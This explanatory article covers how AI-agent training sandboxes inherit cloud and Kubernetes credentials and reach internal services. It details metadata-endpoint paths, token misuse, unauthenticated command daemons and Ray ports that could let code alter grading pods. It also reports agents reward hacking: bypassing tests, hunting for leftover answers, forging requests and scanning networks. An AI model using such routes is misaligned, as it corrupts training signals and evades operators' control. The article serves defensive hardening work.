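# Inherited cloud credentials and metadata endpoints in AI agent training sandboxes

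## What is a training sandbox, and what does it inherit from the cluster it runs on?

A training sandbox is an isolated, short-lived computing environment in which a language model runs commands during training. The model is usually the core of a coding agent, which works through a task over many steps by running shell commands and editing files. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Each recorded and scored attempt is called a rollout, and its commands run in their own sandbox. The trainer is the software that starts rollouts, scores them and updates the model, and it runs outside the sandbox.

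Many sandboxes run on ordinary cloud machines, where a program can often obtain an identity just by running. An inherited credential is a token, key or role that a sandbox holds because of where or how it started, rather than because its task needs it. A model fixing a bug in a Python library doesn't need permission to read a company's storage or delete its virtual machines, but its sandbox may have that permission if nobody has removed it. Cloud engineers have dealt with such credentials for years, because a compromised web server raises the same problem. In training, the sandbox runs a large amount of code written by a model that is rewarded for passing tests.

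*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, where one deployment unit of about 160 machines serves some 3 million sandboxes a day for training and evaluation. The American company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that a single training campaign generated over 100 million rollouts in about four weeks. Nobody checks these sandboxes individually, so a wrong default in the template ends up in every sandbox created from it.

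### Nodes, pods and the control plane

Several published training systems run their sandboxes on Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs software across a group of machines, called a cluster. Each machine is a node, usually a cloud virtual machine. The smallest unit Kubernetes runs is a pod, which is one or more containers that share a network address. A container is a set of processes with its own view of the filesystem. It looks like a separate computer from the inside, but it normally shares the node's kernel (the core of the operating system) with every other container on that node.

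Programs request pods from the cluster's API server. The API server is part of the control plane, the interfaces through which people and programs create, change and delete infrastructure. The cloud provider has its own control plane for virtual machines, disks and databases. A sandbox can inherit access to either control plane.

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that supplies sandboxes for reinforcement learning at Amazon, on a Kubernetes cluster that also carries other work. The team first used a managed code-execution product from Amazon's cloud division. At the time, the product offered one sandbox size, no custom task images and a default limit of 1,000 simultaneous sessions. When many rollouts finished together, calls to stop sessions hit rate limits and rollouts timed out. The team then moved its sandboxes onto the training cluster's own processor nodes,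 which numbered 378 in mid-October 2026. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), an open-source training framework, runs each rollout as a standard Kubernetes job because commercial sandboxes are expensive at training scale. Both teams chose their setups for capacity or cost, and as a side effect, model-written code runs on the same cluster as other work.

Between 3 and 17 October, Sandman created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or about 26,000 per run. These sandboxes usually had two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory each, and one common type of node had enough memory for 21 of them. Sandman later reached its peak of 11,858 simultaneous sandboxes during a scale-up of production jobs, which used sandboxes with only a tenth of a processor each.

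### One rollout from start to finish

The tasks in those 122 runs came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Each task has a written issue, a code repository at a fixed version, a set of tests, and a task image, which is a packaged filesystem containing the repository and the software it depends on.

One of the trainer's worker processes receives the task and requests a sandbox. Sandman's provider, the component that deals with Kubernetes, requests a pod from the API server with the right image, processors and memory. Kubernetes places the pod on a node and the image starts unmodified, except that Sandman mounts a small background program into it. This program accepts commands over the network and runs them in a persistent shell, so files, environment settings and background processes survive between commands. The provider hands over the pod only after a health check.

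The model, which runs on graphics processors elsewhere in the cluster, then produces an action. The worker sends that action to the pod as a command or a file edit, and the output goes back to the model. A sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the model's next action. This wait took up 74–91% of the time in a sample from two of the four campaigns into which Yan and colleagues group the runs.

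When the agent stops, the trainer extracts a patch containing the agent's changes to the original repository. The trainer now leaves test-configuration files out of the patch because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. A second sandbox starts from the same image, the grader restores the official tests there and applies the patch, and the test results become the reward. Because this sandbox is clean, what the agent did in the first one should affect the score only through the patch. The trainer updates the model once it has enough graded attempts at the same tasks.

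The last step is deleting the pod, which is harder than it sounds. A worker may give up on a request that the API server has already accepted, and the pod then starts with no worker waiting for it. In one stress test of an earlier version, 5,904 pods remained until Kubernetes removed them at the end of the job. Yan and colleagues treat this as a problem of cost and capacity, but abandoned pods also matter for security because they keep their network position and any credentials they started with. The current provider remains responsible for a pod after its caller has left, and Kubernetes deletes any remaining pods when the trainer's own pod goes away.

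### Who holds the power to create and delete

Sandman's trust boundary includes the trainer, the graders and the cluster's control plane, and excludes model-written code and pods belonging to other workloads. DeepSeek enforces a similar boundary through the network. Training code calls the platform from trusted GPU servers, sandboxes run untrusted code, and a single gateway is the only permitted path between the two sides.

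The grading sandbox runs both trusted and untrusted code. The grader is trusted, but testing the model's patch means executing it. Yan and colleagues' counts for their four campaigns add up to roughly 1.24 million sandboxes for rollouts and 1.89 million for grading. Protecting only the rollout sandboxes, where the agent runs its commands, would therefore miss more than half of the sandboxes that run model-written code.

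A service account is an identity for software rather than for a person, and Kubernetes and cloud providers each have their own kind. An identity can hold a role, which is a named set of permissions, and a program usually proves its identity by presenting a token. Sandman's provider runs inside the training job under a Kubernetes service account that can create and delete pods in one namespace, a named partition of the cluster. The account cannot create network policies or read the configuration of the checks that the cluster applies to new pods.

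The trainer needs standing permission to create and delete pods because it makes too many requests for a person to approve individually. Yan and colleagues recorded 132 creation requests in one second when two runs started together, compared with an average of 1.8 per second over the campaign, and each of those pods must also be deleted.

If a sandbox had the same permission, model-written code could delete the pods of other rollouts, or the grading pods that decide other attempts' rewards. It could also request new pods with settings of its choosing, and these could lack Sandman's network protections, which the provider adds to each pod it creates. Sandman's pods therefore carry no service-account token. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security architecture for deployed agents on Kubernetes, also recommends this, along with a dedicated namespace for sandboxes in which no identity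 has any role.

How much access a sandbox needs depends on where the agent's control program runs. Sandman keeps that program outside, so the sandbox only has to run the commands it receives. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, runs the complete agent program inside the sandbox. That program has to send model calls to an inference server, so the sandbox's egress (outgoing network traffic) cannot be blocked entirely.

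Stronger isolation does not by itself remove a sandbox's credentials or network access. Sandman runs model-written code as the root user in ordinary containers that share the node's kernel, and its developers claim no protection against a malicious neighbour. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* warns that one kernel vulnerability is enough to escape such a container. Other platforms run some workloads in microVMs, small virtual machines that each isolate one sandbox with its own kernel. But code in a microVM can still use a valid token on its disk and connect to any internal database it has a route to. For this reason, Reflection, which runs some sandboxes in microVMs and others behind a software kernel, enforces network policy separately from either.

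### Four sources of inherited access

The metadata endpoint is a local address where a cloud machine can look up information about itself, including temporary credentials for the machine's role. The cloud provider intends it for software on the node, but a pod on that node may also be able to reach it. Amazon's team found this for sandboxes without its outbound guard, a set of network rules around one sandbox that the sandbox's own processes cannot change.

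Kubernetes has its own credential, a token for the pod's service account, which it can place in the pod's filesystem. Any process with permission to read the file can obtain the token, and the access it grants depends on the roles bound to the service account.

A sandbox can reach internal services because it sits on the same network. These may include databases, package mirrors, dashboards and the command interfaces of other sandboxes, and some accept any caller on the network without a credential. Kubernetes can also list these services in a container's environment variables. Amazon's team estimated from an inventory of one namespace that Kubernetes had been writing about 23,400 such variables into every new container, describing services that belonged almost entirely to another group's agents. Kubernetes adds these variables by default, and Sandman now turns that off.

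The remaining source of access is secrets and storage placed inside the sandbox. Someone may put them there deliberately so that a task can run, and they can give more access than the task needs. Some of Reflection's tasks start several containers within one sandbox, and downloading their images from inside it would require access to the image registry. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that the node supplies the image content instead, so the sandbox doesn't need a registry credential to get the images. Images can also contain leftover data. DeepSeek lets agents build many of its task environments, and it removes residual data before packaging them so that they don't include reference answers.

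Tokens and secrets are already inside the sandbox when the agent starts, while the agent has to reach the metadata endpoint and internal services over the network. Blocking traffic to the metadata endpoint therefore doesn't stop the agent from reading a key in an environment variable. But the agent can do little with that key if it has no network route to the system that accepts it.

### Reachable, used, damaging

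Access is reachable if a process in the sandbox could obtain it by trying, and used if a process obtains it and acts with it. Damage is a further event, in which data leaks or something outside the task breaks, changes or disappears. Reports of security problems tend not to distinguish these three, although each requires a different kind of evidence.

Amazon's team probed its own training pods and confirmed that unguarded ones could get a response from the metadata endpoint. The team deliberately did not test whether they could then obtain credentials. The probe shows that the endpoint was reachable, but it does not show whether any model in training ever tried to reach it.

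DeepSeek has evidence that agents use access that comes with their environment but that the task does not call for. The evidence is from the platform on which DeepSeek both trains and evaluates its models, and Huang and colleagues do not separate the two when they describe misbehaviour. Agents searched the files and channels the platform uses to manage a sandbox, looking for leftover answers. Some sent crafted messages to try to forge requests from the platform's users. Others scanned the network for reachable package mirrors, or fetched published code that already solved the task. None of these cases involves a cloud credential.

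Agents can damage the system they run on, even when they aren't searching for hidden answers. One of DeepSeek's agents, trying to get around newly added file protections, corrupted the filesystem's internal records and forced it to shut down. Another agent ran an ordinary recursive text search from the top of the filesystem. The search read a special file that exposes kernel data, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel.

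## How does a cloud metadata endpoint give a sandbox an identity?

Cloud providers began issuing credentials through metadata endpoints to solve a security problem. A program that reads files from cloud storage has to prove that it has permission, and engineers used to write a key into the program or copy one onto every machine. Amazon Web Services (AWS) removed that step by attaching a metadata endpoint to each of its virtual machines, which it calls instances. Software on an instance can request temporary credentials from the endpoint, and AWS replaces them frequently. AWS's 2019 post *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* gives this security improvement as the purpose of the service.

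The endpoint has the same address on every AWS instance, 169.254.169.254, a link-local address that works only from the machine itself. It provides credentials for the machine's role, the machine's name, and details of its network and storage. The endpoint doesn't check which program sends a request. Any application on the instance can use it, according to *Stealing EC2 instance credentials through the Instance Metadata Service*, a short guide from the security company Datadog.

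A metadata endpoint works well when a machine runs one application, because the machine and the application can share a role. But a Kubernetes node may run dozens of pods for different teams, all sharing one endpoint. If a sandbox on such a node can reach the endpoint, it may be able to act as the node.

The endpoint can also return text that nobody meant a sandbox to read. Whoever launches an instance can attach up to 16 KB of "user data", often a script that sets up the machine. According to AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance*, the endpoint returns this data exactly as supplied, so it also returns any password in the script. SUSE, which sells Kubernetes software, warns in *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* that user data on a hosted cluster can include credentials for the kubelet, the program through which Kubernetes controls a node, and advises against delivering secrets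 this way.

### From a request to a credential

To get credentials, a program requests the role by name from the endpoint. The reply contains an access key, a secret key, a security token and an expiry time. The program uses the keys and the token to sign its requests to other AWS services, where it can do whatever the role permits.

AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains that its command-line tools and software libraries fetch credentials from the endpoint automatically, so most programs never request them explicitly. An agent in training could therefore use the node's identity without looking for it. Suppose the agent is fixing a Python library that uploads files to cloud storage, and it runs a script that calls the real service. The call would fail on a machine with no credentials, but in a sandbox that can reach the endpoint, the AWS library may use the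 node's role to send the request, and the agent would see only that the script worked.

The credentials are temporary, but AWS does not state a fixed lifetime for them. It makes new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. A stolen copy therefore eventually stops working, but code that can still reach the endpoint can request new ones. The credentials also work from other machines until they expire, so deleting a sandbox does not cancel any that its processes have already copied elsewhere. Datadog Security Labs lists having to revoke all temporary sessions as one consequence of such a theft.

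What a sandbox can do with the credentials depends on the node's role. On EKS, AWS's managed Kubernetes service, every node needs some permissions to join the cluster and assign addresses to pods. For example, it can attach a network interface and look up information about its cluster, according to AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata*. AWS considers these permissions undesirable for ordinary pods. A cluster's owner may have added others for convenience, and a sandbox that reaches the endpoint gets those too.

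A node's credentials can also lead to credentials that belong to other workloads. *ECS on EC2* (2025), a study by the security consultancy Latacora, describes an attack called ECScape on ECS, another AWS service for running containers. ECS groups containers into tasks, which resemble pods, and can give each task its own role. In the attack, a malicious container got the machine's credentials from the metadata endpoint and used them to impersonate the ECS agent, the program that connects the machine to the ECS control plane. The control plane then sent the container the credentials of every task on that machine. Security researchers demonstrated the attack without an AI agent. After the disclosure, AWS updated its documentation to warn that containers on a shared instance can potentially reach other tasks' credentials, and to tell customers to block the endpoint.

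### What version 2 protects against

AWS runs two versions of the protocol. In version 1, a program sends an ordinary web request and gets the answer. In version 2, it first opens a session with a PUT request. The endpoint replies with a secret session token, here called a metadata token, which the program includes in every later request. A session can last from one second to six hours. The metadata token works only on the instance where the session began, but the role credentials that a program can get with it can also work elsewhere.

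AWS designed version 2 for cases in which an outsider tricks software on the instance into passing on a request. One such case is server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw that lets an attacker make a web application send a request of the attacker's choosing. A misconfigured firewall or proxy can relay requests in a similar way. AWS found that the vast majority of the misconfigured web firewalls it analysed would not pass on a PUT request. The endpoint also refuses to issue a metadata token if the request carries a header that proxies usually add. (A header is a labelled line of information sent along with a web request.)

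Version 2 came out a few months after Capital One, an American bank, disclosed a breach in July 2019 that affected about 106 million people. The intruder had used a misconfigured web firewall on the bank's AWS servers to get role credentials from the metadata endpoint, and then copied data from the bank's storage. Many security engineers think the breach prompted version 2. In its announcement, AWS calls version 1 "fully secure" and doesn't mention Capital One, but the first weakness it lists is an open web firewall. That close match and the timing make the connection likely.

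An agent in a training sandbox does not need to trick a program into relaying a request, because it can run its own code. That code can send a PUT request, keep the metadata token and use it. AWS deliberately made this easy so that legitimate software could open a session without already having a key. Requiring version 2 therefore does not by itself stop a sandbox from using the node's role.

Google Cloud and Azure serve metadata at the same IPv4 address, but they require a fixed header instead of a session. A request must include `Metadata-Flavor: Google` on a Google machine and `Metadata: true` on an Azure machine. The program can then receive an access token for the identity attached to the machine, which Google calls a service account and Azure calls a managed identity.

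AWS argued in its 2019 post that its session-based design is always stronger than a fixed header, because its analysis had found many SSRF flaws that let an attacker set a request's headers as well as its destination. AWS was comparing its own product with an alternative, and the post gives no counts of these flaws. The difference is small for code that writes its own requests, since a program can add a header as easily as it can open a session. SUSE warns that pods on the hosted Kubernetes services of all three companies can reach the metadata endpoint by default. It recommends restricting that access with network policies, which are Kubernetes rules for the traffic a pod may send or receive.

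### Why one hop can make the difference

Version 2 has one protection that does affect containers. Every packet on an IP network carries a counter, and each machine that forwards the packet subtracts one. When the counter reaches zero, the machine drops the packet. The counter's usual purpose is to stop packets from circling forever in a badly configured network, and it typically starts at 64.

AWS used the IP packet's time-to-live counter to keep metadata tokens from leaving the instance. The hop limit, which an operator can set from 1 to 64, is the counter's starting value in the reply that carries the token. With a limit of 1, a program running directly on the instance receives the reply because nothing has to forward it. If the instance has to forward the reply to another machine, the counter falls to zero and the packet is dropped.

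An ordinary pod has its own network address, and the node passes traffic between the pod and the outside world. The pod is therefore one hop further from the metadata endpoint than a program running directly on the node. The table below shows what happens to the endpoint's reply in each case.

| Where the program runs | Times the node forwards the reply | Hop limit 1 | Hop limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
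| Directly on the node | 0 | Reply arrives | Reply arrives |
| In a pod that uses the node's own network | 0 | Reply arrives | Reply arrives |
| In an ordinary pod with its own network address | 1 | Counter falls to 0 and the node drops the reply | Counter falls to 1 and the reply arrives |

With a hop limit of 1, an ordinary pod's request still reaches the endpoint, which issues a metadata token. The pod never receives the token, so it can't make the later requests that would return credentials.

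Kubernetes also lets a pod share the node's network through a setting called host networking. The pod then uses the node's address, so its traffic isn't forwarded and the hop limit affects it the same way as any other program on the node. Cluster software sometimes needs this setting, but a sandbox that runs a model's commands rarely does.

The hop limit doesn't protect the role's credentials if version 1 is still on. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* defines the limit as the number of hops that the reply to the PUT request can travel. Version 1 has no PUT request or metadata token, so the limit doesn't apply to it. A pod that gets no answer under version 2 could still get the credentials under version 1.

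This can happen automatically, because some AWS libraries try version 2, retry when they get no reply, and then switch to version 1. AWS mentions this behavior as a cause of delays in containers. In a sandbox, it also lets an ordinary library get around a hop limit of 1 without any decision by the agent, if the instance still accepts version 1.

Closing the path this way requires both allowing only version 2 of the metadata service and setting the hop limit to 1. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* warns that requiring version 2 on EKS is not enough unless the hop limit is also 1.

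### How nodes end up with a limit of 2

A hop limit of 2 often comes from following AWS's defaults and advice. With a limit of 1, software in a container that legitimately needs metadata can fail or slow down. AWS suggests that container operators either pass settings such as the cloud region directly to the container or consider raising the limit to 2. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, instances started from the standard image of AWS's Amazon Linux 2023 operating system accept only version 2 and have a limit of 2 so that containers work. A team that uses this image gets the protection against relayed requests, but its pods can still reach the endpoint unless the team lowers the limit.

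The settings can also come from different places. For each one, AWS uses the value given at launch if there is one, otherwise the account default, and otherwise the value from the machine image, so an instance can end up with a mixture. In AWS's example, the account's default hop limit is 1 and the image requires version 2, but the person launching the instance makes metadata tokens optional. The instance then starts with a hop limit of 1 and version 1 switched on. Someone who checked only the hop limit would wrongly think that ordinary pods had no access.

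Changing the account's default does not alter existing instances, so a long-running cluster can contain older nodes with weaker settings alongside newer ones. Operators also have reason to be careful about tightening the older nodes, because AWS warns that requiring version 2 will break software that relies on version 1.

### Containers that a limit of 1 doesn't stop

The hop limit depends on how a container connects to the network, and some containers are closer to the endpoint than their operators expect. Latacora tested this on ECS, with version 2 required and the hop limit set to 1. It used its own test tasks, with no AI agent. ECS offers several ways to connect a task, and the limit kept tasks from the endpoint in only one of the three that Latacora tried:

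- In bridge mode, the default, tasks use a virtual network inside the instance. They could not get metadata, because the reply had to make a second hop.
- In host mode, tasks use the instance's own network. They could get metadata.
- In the mode called awsvpc, each task has its own network interface, which AWS attaches to the instance. Those tasks could get metadata too, and one of them retrieved the credentials for the instance's role.

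In awsvpc mode, a hop limit of 1 does not stop the endpoint's reply, because each task has its own network interface and is a single hop from the endpoint. This is the most surprising of these results, since AWS recommends awsvpc and giving each task its own interface looks like stronger separation than sharing a virtual network. Latacora also couldn't block the endpoint with the firewall rules that AWS lets customers attach to a network interface, because those rules don't apply to traffic for the metadata address. ECS has a separate setting that blocks the endpoint for awsvpc tasks, and Latacora found that AWS had turned it on by default on a newer version of the service.

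In host mode, ECS has a setting that blocks the endpoint, but it also stops the task from using its own role. Latacora found no effective way to block the endpoint while keeping the role.

These results are for ECS and don't carry over directly to Kubernetes, where pods connect to the network differently. But they show that knowing the hop limit is 1 isn't enough to tell whether a container can reach the endpoint. To find out, a training team needs to test from inside a sandbox with the same network settings as the ones used in training.

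### IPv6 and the addresses for containers

AWS also offers the endpoint over IPv6, at fd00:ec2::254. It is off by default, and operators can enable it only on instances with the right hardware and a network that supports IPv6. The IPv4 address stays active, so the instance then has two routes to the same credentials. A network rule that covers only 169.254.169.254 would miss the IPv6 route.

Container credentials come from other addresses. ECS serves each task's role credentials at 169.254.170.2. A newer EKS feature, Pod Identity, gives each pod its own role through 169.254.170.23 and an IPv6 counterpart, fd00:ec2::23. A sandbox shouldn't have such a role unless its task requires one. But if someone has assigned it one, perhaps by reusing another workload's settings, blocking the main metadata address won't stop the agent from obtaining that role's credentials. Turning off the network blocks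 access to both the metadata address and the container credentials. Latacora notes that an ECS task with no network can get neither the instance's metadata nor its own role.

### What Amazon found in its training sandboxes

The clearest published case from training is Sandman, Amazon's sandbox service, which runs its sandboxes on EKS. Its nodes had a hop limit of 2, and Yan and colleagues found that pods could obtain metadata tokens unless they had the outbound guard, whose rules blocked the requests.

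Of Sandman's four training campaigns, A and B ran without the outbound guard, so all their sandboxes were exposed. Campaigns C and D used a modified version of the software that added the guard to every sandbox, so their sandboxes were not exposed.

| Campaign | Training runs | Rollout pods | Grading pods | Exposed to the metadata endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 79,861 | 113,407 | Yes |
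| B | 16 | 40,136 | 59,164 | Yes |
| C | 35 | 396,810 | 568,930 | No |
| D | 39 | 720,332 | 1,147,595 | No |

The training records show 119,997 rollout pod creations in the exposed campaigns, though Yan and colleagues caution that this is not a count of unique pods. Grading pods, which also run model-written code, bring the total to 292,568, or about 9% of the pods in all four campaigns.

The team's probe deliberately stopped at the metadata token. Under version 2, that token is all a program needs to request credentials, and every EKS node has some permissions by default. A process in one of these sandboxes could therefore probably have obtained working credentials, although the team didn't test this. It is more important to know what the credentials would have allowed, but Yan and colleagues don't describe the role attached to their nodes. If the role held only the permissions that a node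 needs to join the cluster, the exposure was much less serious than if it could also read training data or delete machines.

The team fixed the problem for each sandbox and left the hop limit on the nodes at 2. It does not give a reason, but other teams' workloads share the cluster, and some of their software may depend on the endpoint. Because the hop limit did not change, a pod is protected only if the software that created it added the guard, and other workloads without the guard were still exposed when the paper came out.

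Sandman's current templates for software-engineering tasks add the outbound guard, but the service also runs other kinds of work. Sandman reached its peak during a scale-up that ran without any network guards. If those pods were on nodes with the same hop limit, they too could have obtained metadata tokens. Yan and colleagues used the scale-up to measure how fast the service could create sandboxes, and they don't say whether any model-written code ran in them.

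## Which cluster tokens and internal services can a sandbox use?

Blocking the metadata endpoint stops a sandbox from using the node's cloud role, which covers resources such as storage and virtual machines. But the sandbox may still have a Kubernetes service account, which covers the cluster's own objects, such as pods and stored configuration. The cluster network may also have services that accept requests without a token.

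### How a pod gets its token

Every Kubernetes namespace has a service account called `default`. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, a pod runs under this account unless its creator names another one. By default, the kubelet requests a token for the account and writes it to a standard path in the pod, where programs can use it to call the API server. Coding tasks in training rarely need this token because they rarely need to call Kubernetes. An operator can turn off the automatic token for an account or a single pod, and Sandman's pods have no token.

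The token is a JSON Web Token, a short signed text. Anyone who has it can read its contents, but changing them would invalidate the signature. It states:

- the audience, meaning the systems that should accept the token, which is the API server by default;
- the times of issue and expiry;
- the namespace and the service account;
- the pod and the node, each with a name and a unique identifier.

The token's expiry date does little to limit its use. In Kubernetes' example, the token expires 365 days after issue. The kubelet requests a new token once the current one passes 80% of its lifetime or is more than 24 hours old, so a long-running pod always has a valid token.

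The link to the pod is a much tighter limit. The API server checks that the pod named in the token still exists and has the same unique identifier. It starts rejecting the token 60 seconds after the pod's deletion time, which is usually the time the API server accepted the delete request plus a grace period for the pod to shut down. Deleting a sandbox therefore invalidates its Kubernetes token, including any copies sent elsewhere, within a few minutes at most. Credentials copied from the metadata endpoint can keep working after the sandbox is deleted.

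Some tokens don't have this limit. An operator can still manually create a token that never expires and isn't tied to a pod, and before version 1.22 Kubernetes created long-lived tokens automatically. The older tokens also had no audience, so any service that received one could use it to impersonate the sender to every other service, as Kubernetes' *Bound Service Account Tokens* explains.

Systems outside the cluster can also accept Kubernetes tokens, because the API server publishes the keys needed to check their signatures. An outside system that checks only the signature, audience and expiry date will keep accepting a token after its pod is deleted, for up to a year if the token is valid that long.

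### What the token allows

The token identifies an account but doesn't list its permissions. The API server decides whether to allow each request, usually through role-based access control (RBAC). An RBAC role lists the operations allowed on particular kinds of object, such as reading and listing the pods in one namespace. A role binding gives that role to one or more accounts. The API server applies the current bindings to each request, so adding a binding for that account immediately gives more access to tokens already inside running sandboxes.

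The default service account starts with almost no rights. According to the Kubernetes documentation, every service account in a cluster with RBAC gets a role that lets it read the public information needed to verify tokens. If nobody has added other bindings, a sandbox with the default token can authenticate and read some general information about the cluster, but it can't read other pods' secrets or delete anything.

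The default account becomes dangerous when someone gives it more rights for another purpose. Suppose an engineer installs a monitoring tool that needs to list every pod, and binds the necessary role to `default` instead of giving the tool its own account. Every sandbox in the namespace that uses the default account can then list the pods too. Kubernetes also puts all service accounts into one group, and a role bound to that group applies to service accounts in every namespace.

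A trainer's account needs much more access than a sandbox's. For example, the account that Sandman's provider uses can create and delete pods, which model-written code should never be able to do.

A sandbox could get the trainer's account through a configuration mistake. Whoever creates a pod sets its account in one field of the pod's specification. If an engineer builds the sandbox template by copying the trainer's pod specification and leaves that field unchanged, every sandbox runs under the trainer's account. If token mounting is also on, each sandbox holds a token that allows it to create and delete pods. The mistake wouldn't cause any failures during training, because the tasks don't use the token.

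### Services that may not ask for a token

A sandbox with no token can still connect to whatever its network allows. The table lists four internal services that matter for training and the access control that should protect each one.

| Service | Normal purpose | What an accepted caller could change | What should keep a sandbox out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubelet | Starts and supervises the pods on one node | Run commands inside the node's containers and read their logs | The kubelet's own login settings, which may or may not allow anonymous callers |
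| Container runtime | Creates and stops containers on the kubelet's behalf | Any container on the node, and usually the node itself | A local socket file that a pod can't see unless someone shares it with the pod |
| Sandbox command daemon | Runs the trainer's commands inside one sandbox | That sandbox's files and processes, including test results in a grading sandbox | A token for each sandbox and rules on who may connect |
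| Ray | Spreads the training program over many machines | Any code or data on the machines that Ray manages | Network isolation, and a shared token in newer releases |

A sandbox usually cannot reach the container runtime over the network. It gains access when a team shares the runtime's socket file with its pod, often because programs in the pod need to start their own containers. Those programs can then use the runtime to create a container with full access to the node's disk, which gives the sandbox nearly the same power as an administrator of the machine.

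The kubelet listens on the network, so if an operator leaves anonymous access on, it is available to any pod with a route to the node. None of the 41 operational cases Yan and colleagues describe from Sandman involves a sandbox using the kubelet or the container runtime, though they note that their list of failures is not complete.

### The command daemon in Amazon's sandboxes

Each Sandman sandbox has a command daemon, a background program that runs the trainer's commands. It has to accept connections from outside the sandbox because the agent's control program runs elsewhere.

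In earlier deployments, the daemon accepted requests from any caller. When Amazon's team tested this on its own training cluster, an unrelated pod could run commands in sandboxes that had the outbound guard, even from a different node. Yan and colleagues point out that a caller with such access to a grading pod could change its files and its reward.

Blocking a sandbox's outbound traffic does not protect its inbound port. Sandman's outbound guard stops the sandbox from opening connections, but it allows replies on connections opened from outside, because the trainer needs those replies to see command output. The guard does not distinguish the trainer from other pods, so the sandbox also answers requests from unrelated pods.

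None of the four training campaigns had inbound protection, so the daemon in every sandbox accepted unauthenticated commands. In campaigns C and D, every sandbox had the outbound guard, so an agent couldn't connect from its sandbox to another, and the risk came from other pods on the shared cluster. Campaigns A and B had no outbound guard, so an agent could probably have sent commands to another rollout's sandbox or to a grading pod if it had found the address.

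Yan and colleagues' test shows that the sandboxes were open to other pods, but not whether an agent or anyone else exploited this. They write that exploitation was "neither observed nor audited", and the daemon kept no log of requests, so past exploitation is hard to rule out.

Sandman now requires a separate token for each sandbox on every call except health checks. It also has an inbound guard that lets only the trainer's pods and the node connect to the daemon's port. Two short-lived containers install the rules for both guards before the task container starts.

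Giving each sandbox its own token limits the damage from a leaked token. Model-written code runs as root in the same container as the daemon, so it could probably find its own sandbox's token. That token would only let it run commands in that sandbox, where it can already run them. If all the sandboxes shared one token, an agent that found it could use it to authenticate to every other sandbox's daemon.

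Some sandboxes still lacked the protection during the change. In one controlled training comparison, the team turned on tokens only for grading pods that came from a shared pool. When the pool returned an error, the training workers created pods directly, without tokens. This happened for 2,361 gradings, or 4.3% of those in the runs that used the pool. All of those pods had their outbound traffic blocked, so checking only the outbound rules would not have revealed the missing tokens. Yan and colleagues list the token and the inbound guard among Sandman's current defaults.

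### A directory of services in every container

A program needs an address before it can connect to an internal service, and Kubernetes can supply one automatically. A Kubernetes Service is a stable network address for a program that runs in one or more pods. Kubernetes adds environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts, to each new container. These variables hold the addresses and ports of the Services in the container's namespace, and an agent often prints them while working out why a command fails.

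Amazon estimated 23,400 variables per container for a namespace with 3,255 Services, or about seven per Service. These variables repeat each Service's address, port and protocol in several forms. Another group's agents accounted for 3,187 of the Services because each agent had its own.

These variables contain addresses but no passwords, so they don't give a sandbox any access by themselves. They save an agent the work of searching the network, because in a container with the default setting it can list internal addresses by printing its environment. Some of DeepSeek's agents, on the platform it uses for both training and evaluation, scanned for package mirrors on their own initiative.

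Amazon's team removed the variables for campaigns C and D and gave speed as the reason. The variables had slowed training in campaign A, wasting at most 135 GPU-hours, and turning them off made commands run faster in a production test. Removing the variables doesn't block access to the services. A pod can still look up a Service by name through the cluster's DNS if its network rules allow that, and it can still connect to an address it already knows.

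### Ray's position on authentication

Ray is an open-source framework that runs Python programs across many machines. According to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray to Deliver a Unified Open Source AI Compute*, Ray had more than 237 million downloads when it joined the PyTorch Foundation in October 2025, and its uses include model training. Many reinforcement-learning frameworks use Ray to coordinate their workers. In Sandman, the optional pool that hands out sandboxes is a Ray process, and each of the trainer's agent slots has a Ray worker.

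Ray is designed to run whatever code its users submit. Ray's *Security* warns that anyone who can reach the ports for its web dashboard, job submission service, or interactive client can run any code on the cluster. Some of Ray's internal communication also uses a Python format that can execute code when loaded, so a port that appears to accept only data can be dangerous too.

Ray's developers treat this as a consequence of the design. They tell operators to put Ray on an isolated network, run only trusted code on it, and use separate Ray clusters for workloads that must not affect each other. Within one cluster, Ray doesn't try to isolate jobs or restrict what each developer can do.

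A training team should therefore keep sandboxes from reaching Ray's ports and avoid running model-written code as an ordinary Ray task. Sandman runs the model's commands in separate pods instead, and its outbound guard would block access to the ports. Campaigns A and B lacked the guard, and Yan and colleagues don't say whether the sandboxes in those campaigns could reach the trainer's Ray ports. If they could, and the ports required no token, an agent could have run code inside the training job, where the provider holds its permission to create and delete pods.

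### ShadowRay

Attackers have used Ray's open ports outside training. In 2023, researchers reported five vulnerabilities to Anyscale, which maintains Ray. According to Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024), Anyscale fixed four of them in Ray 2.8.1 and said the fifth was not a flaw. Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* describes how the fifth lets a remote attacker run code through the job submission service, and includes Anyscale's reply that Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network.

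In March 2024, the security company Oligo Security reported that attackers were using this route against Ray servers on the public internet, and named the attacks ShadowRay. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targets. Oligo argued that because the vendor disputed the flaw, most automated scanners didn't report it and many teams never learned of it.

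The number of victims is uncertain. Oligo reported that attackers had compromised thousands of exposed servers. In a later account of the same discovery, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*, Oligo said it had seen "a few thousand" exposed servers. Both can be true only if attackers had compromised a large share of the servers Oligo found. Oligo also sells protection against such attacks, so its figures call for some care.

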